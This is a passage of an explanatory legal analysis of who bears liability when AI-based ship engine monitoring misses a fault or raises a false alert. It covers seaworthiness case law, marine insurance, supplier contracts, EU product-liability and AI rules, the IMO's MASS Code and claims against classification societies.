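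Under the Code, a non-conformity means objective evidence that somebody has not met a specified requirement, so an alert isn't automatically one. If the company's own procedure requires a check of every main-engine alert within 24 hours, closing this one unchecked was a non-conformity. If the company has no procedure for alerts, an auditor could reasonably criticise that. When the system misses a fault, there is no alert to report, but the company must investigate after the engine fails. If a false alert delays the ship, recording the cause may prevent the same sensor from delaying it again.

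The company or the ship can lose a certificate it needs to trade if there is a serious breach. Such a breach doesn't by itself make the owner liable for lost cargo, but the cargo owners' lawyers will look for one as evidence of carelessness.

### Whether the ship was fit to sail

The owner's duty to the cargo owners comes from the contract of carriage, which usually includes the Hague Rules of 1924 or their amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules. Under both, the carrier (here the owner) must exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. More than 95 states have ratified one version or the other, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment on the grounding of the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* (Hamblen, 2021, *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*).

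A ship is normally unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have repaired it before sailing. The analyst's honest belief that the bearing was sound therefore makes no difference at this stage. If the system had missed the fault altogether, the ship would have been just as unseaworthy.

If the alert was false, the bearing was sound and the ship was seaworthy. Inspecting the bearing might still delay the ship, but delay alone probably does not make a ship unseaworthy. In *The Aquacharm*, which Hamblen discusses, the master loaded too much cargo for the ship to pass through the Panama Canal. The court held that the ship was seaworthy because the mistake endangered nobody's property and caused only delay and expense.

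Who pays for the delay then depends mainly on the contract. Under many time charters, the charterer stops paying hire while a machinery breakdown keeps the ship from working. Whether hire also stops during three days spent opening a healthy engine depends on the wording, so the owner should settle this before signing.

### Readings that deserved a second look

In July 2011 the main engine of the tanker *Cape Bonny* broke down on a voyage from Argentina to China while the ship was trying to avoid a typhoon. The English judgment, as summarised by CMI, an international association of maritime lawyers, is probably the closest decided case to the invented one. The owner had paid for a tow and asked the cargo owners to contribute. Under the principle of general average, everyone with property on a ship in danger shares the cost of saving it in proportion to its value. If the ship in the invented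 case is worth $30 million and the surviving cargo $10 million, the cargo owners' share of the tug's fee is:

$4 million × 10 / (30 + 10) = $1 million

The owner can't collect that share if its own breach of the contract caused the danger. The *Cape Bonny*'s owner lost for this reason. The ship had sailed with an abnormally worn main bearing, damaged oil filters and metal particles in the lubricating oil. In May the crew had measured the crankshaft's deflection, which can change when a worn bearing no longer supports the shaft evenly. The judge held that a prudent engineer or superintendent would have followed up by measuring the bearing's clearance, and that this would have revealed the wear. Mondaq's *Cape Bonny Tankschiffahrts GmbH Co KG v Ping An Property and Casualty* notes that the deflection readings were well within their limits.

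An owner who dismisses an alert can therefore expect little help from the fact that no reading had crossed the engine maker's limit. Even if nine in ten alerts are false, an analyst who closes them all without asking the crew for a half-hour check on a ship's only engine may still be careless. But due diligence requires only reasonable care. If the crew had checked the sensor and measured the bearing, and an experienced engineer had reasonably but wrongly concluded that the bearing was sound, the owner might escape liability.

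The careless act must also have caused the loss. On the *Cape Bonny*, the engineers should have inspected a representative sample of the filter elements in May, and their failure to do so was a lack of due diligence. But only some of the elements had damage, and the judge couldn't find that the sample would probably have included one of them. Suppose a filter has 50 elements, three of them damaged, and a careful engineer would pick ten at random. The chance of picking at least one damaged element is:

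1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 49.6 per cent

With 11 elements the chance is 53 per cent. Courts decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so on these figures one more element could change the result. However, judges weigh all the evidence and rarely have such a clear-cut calculation. In the invented case, the court would ask whether a check between 1 and 11 June would probably have revealed the wear. If the wear was still too slight to measure, the owner may not be liable even if closing the alert was careless.

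Causation can be the hardest part of a claim to prove. The *Libra* grounded after the master left the marked channel, and the crew had not put a warning about unreliable depths on the chart. Quadrant Chambers' *Unseaworthiness in the Supreme Court* (2021), by the cargo owners' lawyers, says their case had unusual help because the master effectively admitted that the missing warning mattered. An analyst's written reason for closing an alert could help cargo owners in the same way.

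### The owner can't hand the duty to someone else

In *The Muncaster Castle* (*Riverstone Meat Company, Pty., Ltd. v. Lancashire Shipping Company, Ltd*, 1961), a carrier had a reputable repair firm open some inspection covers for a survey. A fitter failed to tighten the nuts properly afterwards, and seawater got in and damaged the cargo. The House of Lords held the carrier liable, even though nobody could have seen the mistake by looking, because a carrier answers for the carelessness of anyone it uses to make the ship seaworthy.

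The *Libra*'s owner tried to limit that principle, arguing that it had done enough by providing competent officers, up-to-date charts and a proper system for planning voyages. The cargo owners' expert did not criticise its safety management, but the owner lost. Hamblen held it responsible for its officers' careless planning before departure, and named main-engine work by engine makers and chief engineers as other examples of specialist work for which the carrier remains responsible.

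By analogy, the owner in the invented case answers for the analyst, even if the centre had an excellent procedure and the analyst ignored it. The owner would probably still be liable if it had hired the engine maker or a specialist firm to watch the engine. It is less clear whether the owner answers for a software developer who trained the model years earlier. Cargo owners would compare the developer with the careless fitter. The shipowner would compare the developer with a shipbuilder, because a carrier isn't liable for mistakes a builder made before the carrier took over the ship if reasonable care couldn't have revealed them. The fitter is the better comparison if the developer still updates the model and advises on this engine. Whether the owner can recover the money from the developer is a separate question.

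The owner might also argue that the duty had not begun when the analyst made the mistake. The duty runs from at least the start of loading until the ship sails, and the analyst closed the alert a week before loading. This argument would probably fail, because the owner already had charge of the ship and could still have reviewed the alert during loading.

### Who has to prove what

Cargo owners who claim that a ship was unseaworthy must first prove that it was and that this caused the loss. The carrier must then prove due diligence. CMI sets out this order in its summary of *The Eurasian Dream*, a case about a fire on a car carrier. In the invented case, the cargo owners would have to show that the bearing was already defective on 11 June. The alert supports this, but it may have had nothing to do with the failure if contaminated oil from a tank first used on 15 June destroyed the bearing.

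The carrier also has a duty to look after the cargo throughout the voyage, and its burden of proof here is heavier. Sumption (2018) held in *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* that when cargo loaded in good condition arrives damaged, the carrier must show that it took reasonable care or that an exception in the Rules applies. In that case, condensation had wetted coffee beans in 18 of 20 containers, and the lack of evidence on how many layers of protective paper the carrier's stevedores had used counted against the carrier. A shipowner who has lost the record of why somebody closed an alert could also struggle to prove reasonable care.

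#### Hidden defects

One exception covers latent defects that due diligence could not have discovered. It helps the owner most when the monitoring system has missed a fault. The owner has a good defence if the fault gave no signal, like the loose wire on the *Dali*, and the crew made the usual checks with care. The defence would be weaker if a sensor had been broken for months, because a working one might have made the defect easy to discover.

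Due diligence requires the owner to take the precautions that a reasonable person with the skill and knowledge that the owner had, or should have had, would have taken, which may not include every precaution that seems obvious afterwards. In *The Amstelslot* (*Union of India v. N.V. Reederij Amsterdam*, 1963), a ship's reduction gear broke down, and the House of Lords held that the owner had proved due diligence. For a missed alert, this suggests asking whether the owner tested the system sensibly and knew its limits, not whether a different threshold would have caught the fault.

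#### Mistakes in managing the ship

Another exception protects the carrier from liability for mistakes by the master, crew or other employees in navigating or managing the ship. It doesn't cover an owner whose lack of due diligence before sailing caused the loss, so it probably wouldn't apply in the invented case.

If the bearing was sound on departure and the chief engineer carelessly dismissed an alert that arrived on 15 June, the exception could apply, and the cargo owners or their insurers would bear the loss. Who pays for the same mistake can therefore depend on whether the ship has sailed. Hamblen accepted such results because the Rules apply the seaworthiness duty only before and at the beginning of the voyage. But if the chief engineer dismissed the alert because the owner had never set up a proper way to deal with them, that failure dates from before departure and the owner loses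 the exception. The exception also covers care of the ship, not care of the cargo, so it may not protect an owner whose crew ignores an alert about refrigeration for a fruit cargo.

Some American decisions have separated seaworthiness from navigation more sharply than English law does. In *The Jalavihar* (1997), a US appeals court wrote that a master's negligence over the movement of the ship would be a navigational error, not an unseaworthy condition. English law doesn't treat the two as mutually exclusive. Hamblen found that such a division also conflicted with a 1901 US Supreme Court decision, which required all the owner's employees to use the ship's equipment diligently until departure. An American court might well, therefore, reach the English result on a neglected bearing.

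### An owner who never fitted monitoring

Going without alerts would not necessarily protect an owner. Without a monitoring system, there would be no record of a warning on 1 June, but the owner would still have to prove due diligence and might have little to show beyond an old inspection report.

Seaworthiness standards can rise as equipment improves. Other owners' practice is relevant but not conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held that tugs without working radio receivers were unseaworthy, although tug owners did not generally supply them. With radios, the masters could have heard a storm warning and taken shelter. The decision is American and concerns a different device, but cargo owners could cite it to argue that a ship without AI monitoring was unseaworthy.

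The argument against an owner who had no predictive monitoring is still fairly weak in 2026. Most owners use traditional surveys, there is little good evidence of how many faults the newer systems catch, and nobody could say with confidence that a particular product would have detected this bearing fault. The argument is stronger if the owner did not fit a simple bearing-temperature sensor that the engine maker recommends and sister ships already carry. It is stronger still if the owner bought a system and switched it off to avoid the alerts. Courts may expect reliable monitoring on critical machinery as it becomes cheaper and more common, but no decision yet sets that standard.

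### The chief engineer

Cargo owners normally claim against the carrier, not the chief engineer. If they sue an employee, the Hague-Visby Rules give that person the carrier's defences and limits on liability. The chief engineer has more to fear from dismissal, the loss of a certificate of competency or a criminal charge.

Under the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, the government can order an inquiry into an officer who appears unfit or seriously negligent, and the inquiry can suspend or cancel the officer's certificate. A master or seafarer also commits a crime under the Act if their deliberate act or neglect of duty causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury, or serious damage to a ship or its machinery. Someone who took all reasonable steps to carry out that duty has a defence. Other countries have their own laws, and a coastal state may prosecute after a wreck or an oil spill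 in its waters.

In the hypothetical case, the chief engineer never saw the alert, so it is hard to see what duty they neglected. If the system had missed the fault, they could still face questions about their routine rounds and oil checks. An engineer who received the alert and closed it without inspecting the bearing is much more likely to be held responsible. But engineers also have a reason to dismiss alerts, because the company may blame them for delaying the ship if an alert proves false.

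Class rules put engineers in charge of a monitoring scheme whose model they can't examine, so they have good reason to object that they may take the blame for it. Engineers should answer only for work they can do. That includes checking a sensor, taking a portable reading, following a trend and recording why they closed an alert, but not finding out why a neural network gave no warning.

*The Eurasian Dream* supports this division. In 1998 a small fire spread through the car carrier because the crew didn't know how to deal with it. The managers had not trained them properly, and the ship carried many irrelevant or obsolete manuals but no concise fire manual written for that ship. The judge held the carrier liable because the crew's lack of knowledge and the poor documents helped make the ship unseaworthy. By analogy, an owner who installs a monitoring system with a 400-page handbook and no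 training may have made the ship unseaworthy, and the engineer's ignorance would then count against the owner.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. It depends on the engineer having enough time, information and authority, and a prosecutor abroad may not be interested in how the company divided the work. An engineer who disagrees with the shore centre should therefore put the disagreement in writing and keep a copy.

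### The hull insurer

The owner's protection and indemnity club, a mutual insurer that shipowners join, normally covers the owner's liability for cargo. The hull and machinery insurer covers the ship itself, so the owner would claim the $3 million for the engine from that insurer.

Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, the insurer doesn't pay for ordinary wear and tear unless the policy provides for it. A widely used set of terms, the Institute Time Clauses – Hulls of 1983, covers damage caused by a latent defect in the machinery or by the negligence of the crew or repairers. Under these terms, the insurer usually pays for the damage that a defective bearing does to the crankshaft but not for the bearing itself. Additional clauses can extend the cover, including to damage caused by anyone's negligence. The cargo ship *DC Merwestone* was insured under both the 1983 terms and the additional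 clauses when it flooded, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Versloot Dredging BV and Another v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG*.

The cover for latent defects and negligence doesn't apply if the damage resulted from a lack of due diligence by the insured, the owners or the managers. This condition is narrower than the carrier's duty to cargo owners, because only carelessness by those named counts, and a junior analyst may not be among them. The 1995 edition of the clauses also names superintendents and onshore management, which might include the head of the shore centre. An owner with a monitoring centre should ask the insurer which edition applies and whose lack of diligence counts under it.

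An ordinary hull policy does not pay for time lost to a false alert. Loss-of-hire insurance usually pays only for delay caused by damage that the hull policy covers, so the owner may bear the entire cost of opening a healthy engine.

#### Knowing and not wanting to know

Most hull insurance runs for a fixed period, and these policies contain no implied promise that the ship is seaworthy. However, under the 1906 Act, the insurer isn't liable for a loss attributable to unseaworthiness if the ship went to sea in that state with the insured's "privity", or knowledge (quoted in Litigation Letter's *‘Blind Eye’ Knowledge*). The insurer has to prove that the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed, that this caused the loss and that the insured knew of the defect that caused it (Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine Insurance*).

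Deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as knowing. The leading case is *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)*, about a ship badly damaged in 1990 by a fire that its master failed to put out. The insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers. The judges rejected the argument (Steyn, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2001). Lord Clyde, one of the judges, explained that blind-eye knowledge needs at least a suspicion of the truth and a refusal to investigate it, and nobody had found that the owners suspected either problem.

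An earlier judge drew a similar line in *The Gloria* (1935), holding that merely omitting precautions which might have revealed a defect doesn't make an owner privy to it. An owner who never bought monitoring is therefore safe from this particular defence, though not from a claim of carelessness. Applied to stored alerts, the two cases suggest these results:

| What happened ashore | Blind-eye knowledge? |
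|---|---|
| The analyst thought the sensor was faulty, and nobody else saw the alert | No, because nobody suspected the bearing |
| The managers were too busy to read the list of alerts | Probably not, although this may be careless |
| The fleet director suspected the bearing was failing and forbade a check until after the voyage | Probably yes |
| The director told staff to hide all alerts before every sailing | Uncertain, unless the director suspected a fault on this ship |

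No court has decided whether a company "knows" about an unread alert on its server. Since blind-eye knowledge requires suspicion, there is a good argument that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's must have suspected the problem. The insurer would therefore want to know who opened the alert, when, and whom they told. The owner can lose the cargo claim because an analyst was careless and still keep its hull insurance because no manager suspected anything.

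### Stored alerts as evidence

Alerts can also matter before a policy begins. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk, including important facts that a reasonable search of its own information would reveal. An insurer could argue that such a search should have turned up 20 unresolved alerts about the same engine. If the owner left them out without being deliberate or reckless, and the insurer would have charged $125,000 instead of $100,000, it can reduce the $3 million payment in proportion:

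$3 million × 100,000 / 125,000 = $2.4 million

The owner doesn't have to send the insurer every routine alert. A short account of open faults on critical machinery, with the results of any checks, would be far more useful.

Lord Clyde saw no duty on the insured to volunteer its whole case once there is a dispute, since the insurer can obtain relevant documents through the court's disclosure process. These would probably include the alert, the analyst's note and earlier alerts from the same sensor. They may help the owner, for example if they show that the crew checked the bearing on 2 June and found nothing wrong, or damage its case if the analyst wrote "probably real, but we sail next week".

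Nobody should change the recorded reason for closing an alert after an accident. After the *DC Merwestone* flooded, its manager lied about what the crew had done when the bilge alarm sounded, apparently to hide the owners' possible responsibility (Litigation Letter's *Collateral lies not fatal to insurance claims*). The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the owners could still recover because the lie was irrelevant to the insurers' liability. An owner who changes the reason for closing a bearing alert may not recover, since that reason could decide whether the insurer has to pay.

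## Deciding what suppliers and classification societies answer for

A shipowner who has paid for ruined cargo and a wrecked engine may try to recover the money from the supplier whose system missed the fault, or from the classification society that approved that system. The shipowner remains liable to the cargo owners no matter who did the monitoring, so how much it recovers from the supplier depends mainly on their contract.

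### What the supply contract covers

Many suppliers describe their service as advisory, meaning that the owner makes every maintenance decision and the supplier accepts no liability for the result. This is fair if the supplier sends a correct alert and the owner ignores it, but much less fair if the supplier's analyst closes a real alert without telling anyone, because the owner then has no decision to make. The owner should ask for contract wording that makes the supplier liable for alerts it fails to pass on, even if it isn't liable for what the owner does with its advice.

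Suppliers who accept liability usually cap it, often at one year's fees. If the annual fee is $40,000 a ship and the supplier's mistake causes a $9 million loss, like the bearing failure in the earlier example, the owner recovers 0.4 per cent of the loss. Suppliers have a reasonable argument for a cap, since one such claim would equal a year's fees from 225 ships. SHIPMAN 2009, the shipping association BIMCO's standard contract between owners and ship managers, caps the manager's liability for each incident at ten times the annual fee, except for the manager's own deliberate or reckless acts. The same multiple would raise the supplier's cap to $400,000. The owner could also ask for a cap equal to the supplier's liability insurance, and for no cap if the supplier conceals a known fault in its software.

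English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions have to be reasonable. But these rules generally don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. A Greek owner and a Finnish supplier who choose English law may therefore be bound by whatever liability cap they agreed to.

Unless the contract sets a higher standard, a service supplier in English law has to use reasonable care and skill. A missed fault alone doesn't prove carelessness. A guaranteed detection rate looks like a solution, but one ship has too few faults to test it. Suppose the supplier promises to catch at least three of four faults a year. The chance of breaking that promise with a system that catches 80 per cent of faults is:

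1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 18 per cent

A system that catches only 60 per cent would still meet the promised standard 48 per cent of the time. Response times are easier to enforce. The supplier could promise to phone the ship within two hours of any alert that leaves less than a week to decide, and to send a written diagnosis within 24 hours. A small refund for a late call shouldn't be the owner's only remedy, because the engine may fail during the delay.

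The owner and the supplier also need to tell each other about changes. The owner should report overhauls, new sensors and changes of fuel, or the supplier can argue that its model was working from an outdated baseline. The supplier should report software updates, outages and faults that the same model missed on other ships. An owner could borrow wording from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help by "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes" and giving them technical documents and access for testing. That duty doesn't apply directly to AI in marine equipment, but a contract can include it.

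A clause saying the owner "owns the data" may achieve little, because English law doesn't clearly treat information as property. The contract should instead list who may copy the readings, train models on them, give them to a competitor and keep them after the contract ends. The EU's Data Act gives users of many connected products a right to the data those products generate. That right generally doesn't cover the results a supplier's model produces from the data, so the owner still needs a contractual right to old alert scores and model versions.

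### When an engineer can claim against the software maker

A contract between owner and supplier doesn't bind an injured engineer. Suppose a monitoring system reports a main bearing as healthy, but the bearing overheats and the oil mist in the crankcase explodes, burning an engineer. The engineer may have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old directive still covers earlier products (European Union), so it applies to most systems now at sea.

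The directive's final text, published by the Council of the European Union, treats software as a product. A digital service that a product needs to perform its functions can count as a component, so a model that runs ashore could be one. The maker can be liable even if it was not careless, but only for certain losses.

| Loss after the explosion | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The engineer's injuries and resulting loss of wages | Yes |
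| The engineer's own phone, used for both work and private calls | Yes |
| The ship's engine | No, because it is used only for professional purposes |
| A trading company's cargo | No, for the same reason |
| The owner's lost income while the ship is under repair | No, because a company can't claim for its own loss |

The directive covers only losses suffered by individuals, although an injured person's heirs, or an insurer that has paid that person, can take over the claim. The shipowner's hull insurer can't use the directive to recover the cost of the engine.

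#### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product exists to prevent damage, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. A missed fault counts against a monitoring system but doesn't settle the case, because no system catches everything. How the supplier presented the product matters too. A supplier that promised "no surprise failures" would be in a weaker position than one that gave a tested detection rate of 80 per cent. Showing that a later version would have caught the fault isn't enough to prove that the earlier one was defective.

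The engineer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the engineer has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant records, such as test results and the model's version history. The court can also require the supplier to present them in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.

If the supplier fails to disclose the records, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the damage was caused by an obvious malfunction, which might include a temperature display frozen for a week. The most important presumption for a neural network applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The engineer then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

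#### Defences and limits

The supplier has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though a country may remove this defence for some products. It can't defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if its own software update caused the defect, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. The engineer's own carelessness can reduce the compensation the supplier owes, but the shipowner's carelessness doesn't. Neither an "advisory only" clause nor a liability cap affects the engineer's claim.

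A shipowner that develops a monitoring system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. It could therefore be liable to its engineer for a software defect, as well as under employment law.

The directive may not help many seafarers, however, because it covers only products supplied or first used commercially in the EU. If a Korean yard installs the system on a ship that a Liberian company runs between Asia and Africa, an injured Filipino engineer may have to rely on the employment contract or on another country's law. This gap in coverage may hurt the engineer more than any difficulty in proving a defect.

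### Where marine equipment stands under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess under an EU law listed in Annex I of the Act. Section B of that annex includes Directive 2014/90/EU on marine equipment, which covers items that international conventions require on EU-flagged ships, such as fire detectors and lifeboats. The directive does not usually cover an ordinary vibration monitor on a pump.

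Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the amended Act apply to high-risk AI related to Section B products. Article 6(1) defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 60a allows EU countries to permit trials in real conditions under an agreed test plan. The remaining articles amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards for marine equipment containing AI safety components. Until it does, the requirements don't bind the maker of a shipboard fire detector directly. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test schemes called regulatory sandboxes, will also apply, but only once the marine rules include those requirements.

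The amendment to the marine equipment directive has applied since 27 July 2026, but the rules for classifying Annex I systems as high-risk apply from 2 August 2028. In 2026 the EU also moved its machinery law to Section B, so most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The machinery law excludes machinery installed on seagoing ships, so this change affects port cranes more than engine-room equipment.

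#### Whether an advisory monitor is a safety component

A monitor labelled advisory can still be a safety component. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or assisting users, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also says such systems are not automatically safety components.

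A monitor that an owner uses only to time the replacement of galley fan bearings is very unlikely to qualify as a safety component. A system sold to prevent crankcase explosions has a safety purpose even if it only gives advice. A main-engine monitor sold to cut maintenance costs is harder to classify. While the crew continues all the usual inspections, its failure arguably adds no danger. If the owner drops an inspection because of it, a missed fault could hurt someone, and the argument for calling it a safety component becomes much stronger. Even then, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the listed laws and needs outside assessment.

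### Monitoring machinery with few or no crew

An advisory system depends on having someone who can act on its advice, which is harder on a ship without engineers. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships and is not mandatory, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

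The code applies to a ship only if the ship uses autonomous or remotely operated technology to support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do in running it, and the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A conventional cargo ship that installs a vibration monitor and keeps its engineers is therefore unlikely to need a certificate under the code.

For machinery, the IMO calls for measures to detect malfunctions and keep the ship operating safely when they occur. The machinery must also tolerate losing its connection with shore. Qualified people, on board or ashore, should be available to monitor faults, verify their causes and take corrective action. A remote operator can start a standby pump or reduce the engine's load, but can't refit a loose sensor or replace a bearing. A ship without engineers on board therefore needs more standby machinery and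 earlier warnings than one with them.

The machinery chapter doesn't set a detection rate or a minimum warning time. The chapters on navigation and remote operations list expected performances under their goals, but the machinery chapter lists none, so the shipowner and flag state have to agree on what performance is good enough.

Under the code, ships should keep logged data for at least 30 days, but a worn bearing can take eight weeks to fail. It is safer to follow the class rule for approved monitoring and keep the readings until someone next opens the machine.

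The code also makes a human master responsible for the ship at all times, though the master may work ashore if nobody is on board. Companies that develop, deploy or operate software need ways to ensure accountability, and the software must be traceable to them. That will help investigators, but the code doesn't specify how the master's company and the software maker share a loss.

### When a classification society can be liable

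A classification society's approval of a monitoring scheme may reassure an owner, a charterer or an insurer, but courts have seldom made societies pay when a ship they approved was lost.

The leading English case concerns the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier that developed cracks in its hull in 1986 while carrying metal concentrates from South America. A surveyor from the Japanese classification society now called ClassNK first recommended permanent repairs, then let the ship continue with temporary ones. The ship sank days later. The cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest of their loss, about $5.7 million.

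In 1995 the House of Lords held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, thought this duty would upset the division of risk between carriers and cargo owners under the Hague Rules and add another layer of insurance. He also gave weight to the societies' role in promoting safety at sea. Lord Lloyd dissented, arguing that the surveyor's close involvement justified a duty under ordinary principles.

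The *Nicholas H* decision may not protect a classification society against a claim by an injured engineer. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. The judges distinguished the *Nicholas H* because it concerned lost cargo and the special rules that govern it.

Shipowners have had little more success than cargo owners in suing classification societies. In *Sundance Cruises* (1993), a shipowner sued ABS for $264 million after its cruise ship struck a rock off British Columbia and sank. The owner alleged that ABS surveyors had missed defects, but a US appeals court rejected the claim. It held that an owner can't treat a class certificate as a guarantee that the ship is sound, because the owner remains responsible for the ship, and noted that ABS had charged only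 $85,000. An owner who sued because an approved monitor missed a fault would probably lose in New York too.

Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, in New York after the tanker *Prestige* broke up off the Spanish coast in 2002 and spilled heavy fuel oil. In 2012 a US federal appeals court ruled for ABS because Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. Proof of ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. The court left open whether a classification society has any duty to a coastal state to avoid reckless conduct.

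A classification society may also claim that a state's immunity protects it from being sued. The Italian society Rina did so after the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Rina in Genoa, and it argued that it shared Panama's immunity because it had certified the ship for Panama. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that immunity didn't prevent the Italian court from hearing the case unless Rina had used public powers, which the Italian court had to check. The EU court did not decide whether Rina had been careless or owed anyone compensation.

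Classification societies do sometimes lose in court. In the same year as the *Prestige* ruling, France's highest court upheld Rina's conviction for pollution from the tanker *Erika*. But anyone who sues a society over an approved monitoring system faces several obstacles, including the society's contract terms, which normally limit what its client can recover.

### Selling the software and approving it

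Some classification societies, or companies in their groups, also sell software. ClassNK helped develop CMAXS, a system that monitors ships' main engines and diagnoses faults. ABS launched a software company, ABS Wavesight, in 2022. A society that approves its own group's product has a financial reason to be lenient, and competing suppliers may suspect that their own products face stricter tests. They may also have to show the society confidential details of their models to win approval.

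Societies reply that they keep commercial work separate from classification, using different staff or companies, and that outside auditors check their procedures. They also argue that people who have built a monitoring system know better what to ask when they assess one. The IMO's rules for statutory work, which is inspection and certification on behalf of governments, support the separation by barring organisations from designing, manufacturing or supplying the items they certify.

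Those safeguards are useful but incomplete. The statutory ban may not cover approving a monitor to reduce class surveys, because that is mainly the society's own business, not work for a government. Separate staff also do not remove the group's interest in the sale. A better safeguard would be for another society to test the product on faults chosen by neither its developers nor the seller's surveyors, and to publish the results. An owner can ask for this before buying.

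Selling software may also weaken a society's legal protection. The *Nicholas H* decision rested partly on the society's public role, and *Sundance Cruises* partly on the owner's responsibility for its ship. A company that sells a monitor is an ordinary supplier under the sales contract. If an injured engineer sues under the new EU directive, the company is also a manufacturer, regardless of its parent's work on shipping safety.

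### Who could have prevented it, and who pays

The table applies where the contract of carriage is governed by English law and the Hague-Visby Rules, the hull insurance is ordinary, and the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees. For damaged cargo, "owner" includes the owner's liability insurer. The gap between who can prevent a loss and who pays for it is widest for supplier mistakes. A higher cap would narrow that gap, as would tying part of the supplier's fee to response times and the results of independent tests.

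| What went wrong | Best placed to prevent it | Who now bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor could detect the fault | Owner, with the equipment maker's list of failure modes | Hull insurer for the engine; cargo owners for the cargo if the owner used due diligence |
| A sensor had been dead for months | Owner, by testing it; supplier, by making the system report it | Owner for the cargo; hull insurer for the engine unless the owner's or managers' lack of care caused the damage |
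| The model missed clear signs of a fault | Supplier | Owner or hull insurer, apart from the capped amount |
| A software update made the model worse | Supplier | The same, although an injured engineer may be able to claim from the supplier |
| A supplier's analyst closed a real alert before sailing | Supplier | Owner for the cargo; hull insurer for the engine in most cases |
| The crew wrongly dismissed an alert after sailing | Chief engineer, if the owner provided enough time, training and authority | Cargo owners for the cargo; hull insurer for the engine |
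| A false alert delayed the ship | Supplier and owner, when they set and test the threshold | Owner or charterer, depending on the charter |
| The society approved a monitor that could not detect the fault | Supplier and society, by testing each failure mode | Owner, cargo owners or hull insurer; rarely the society |
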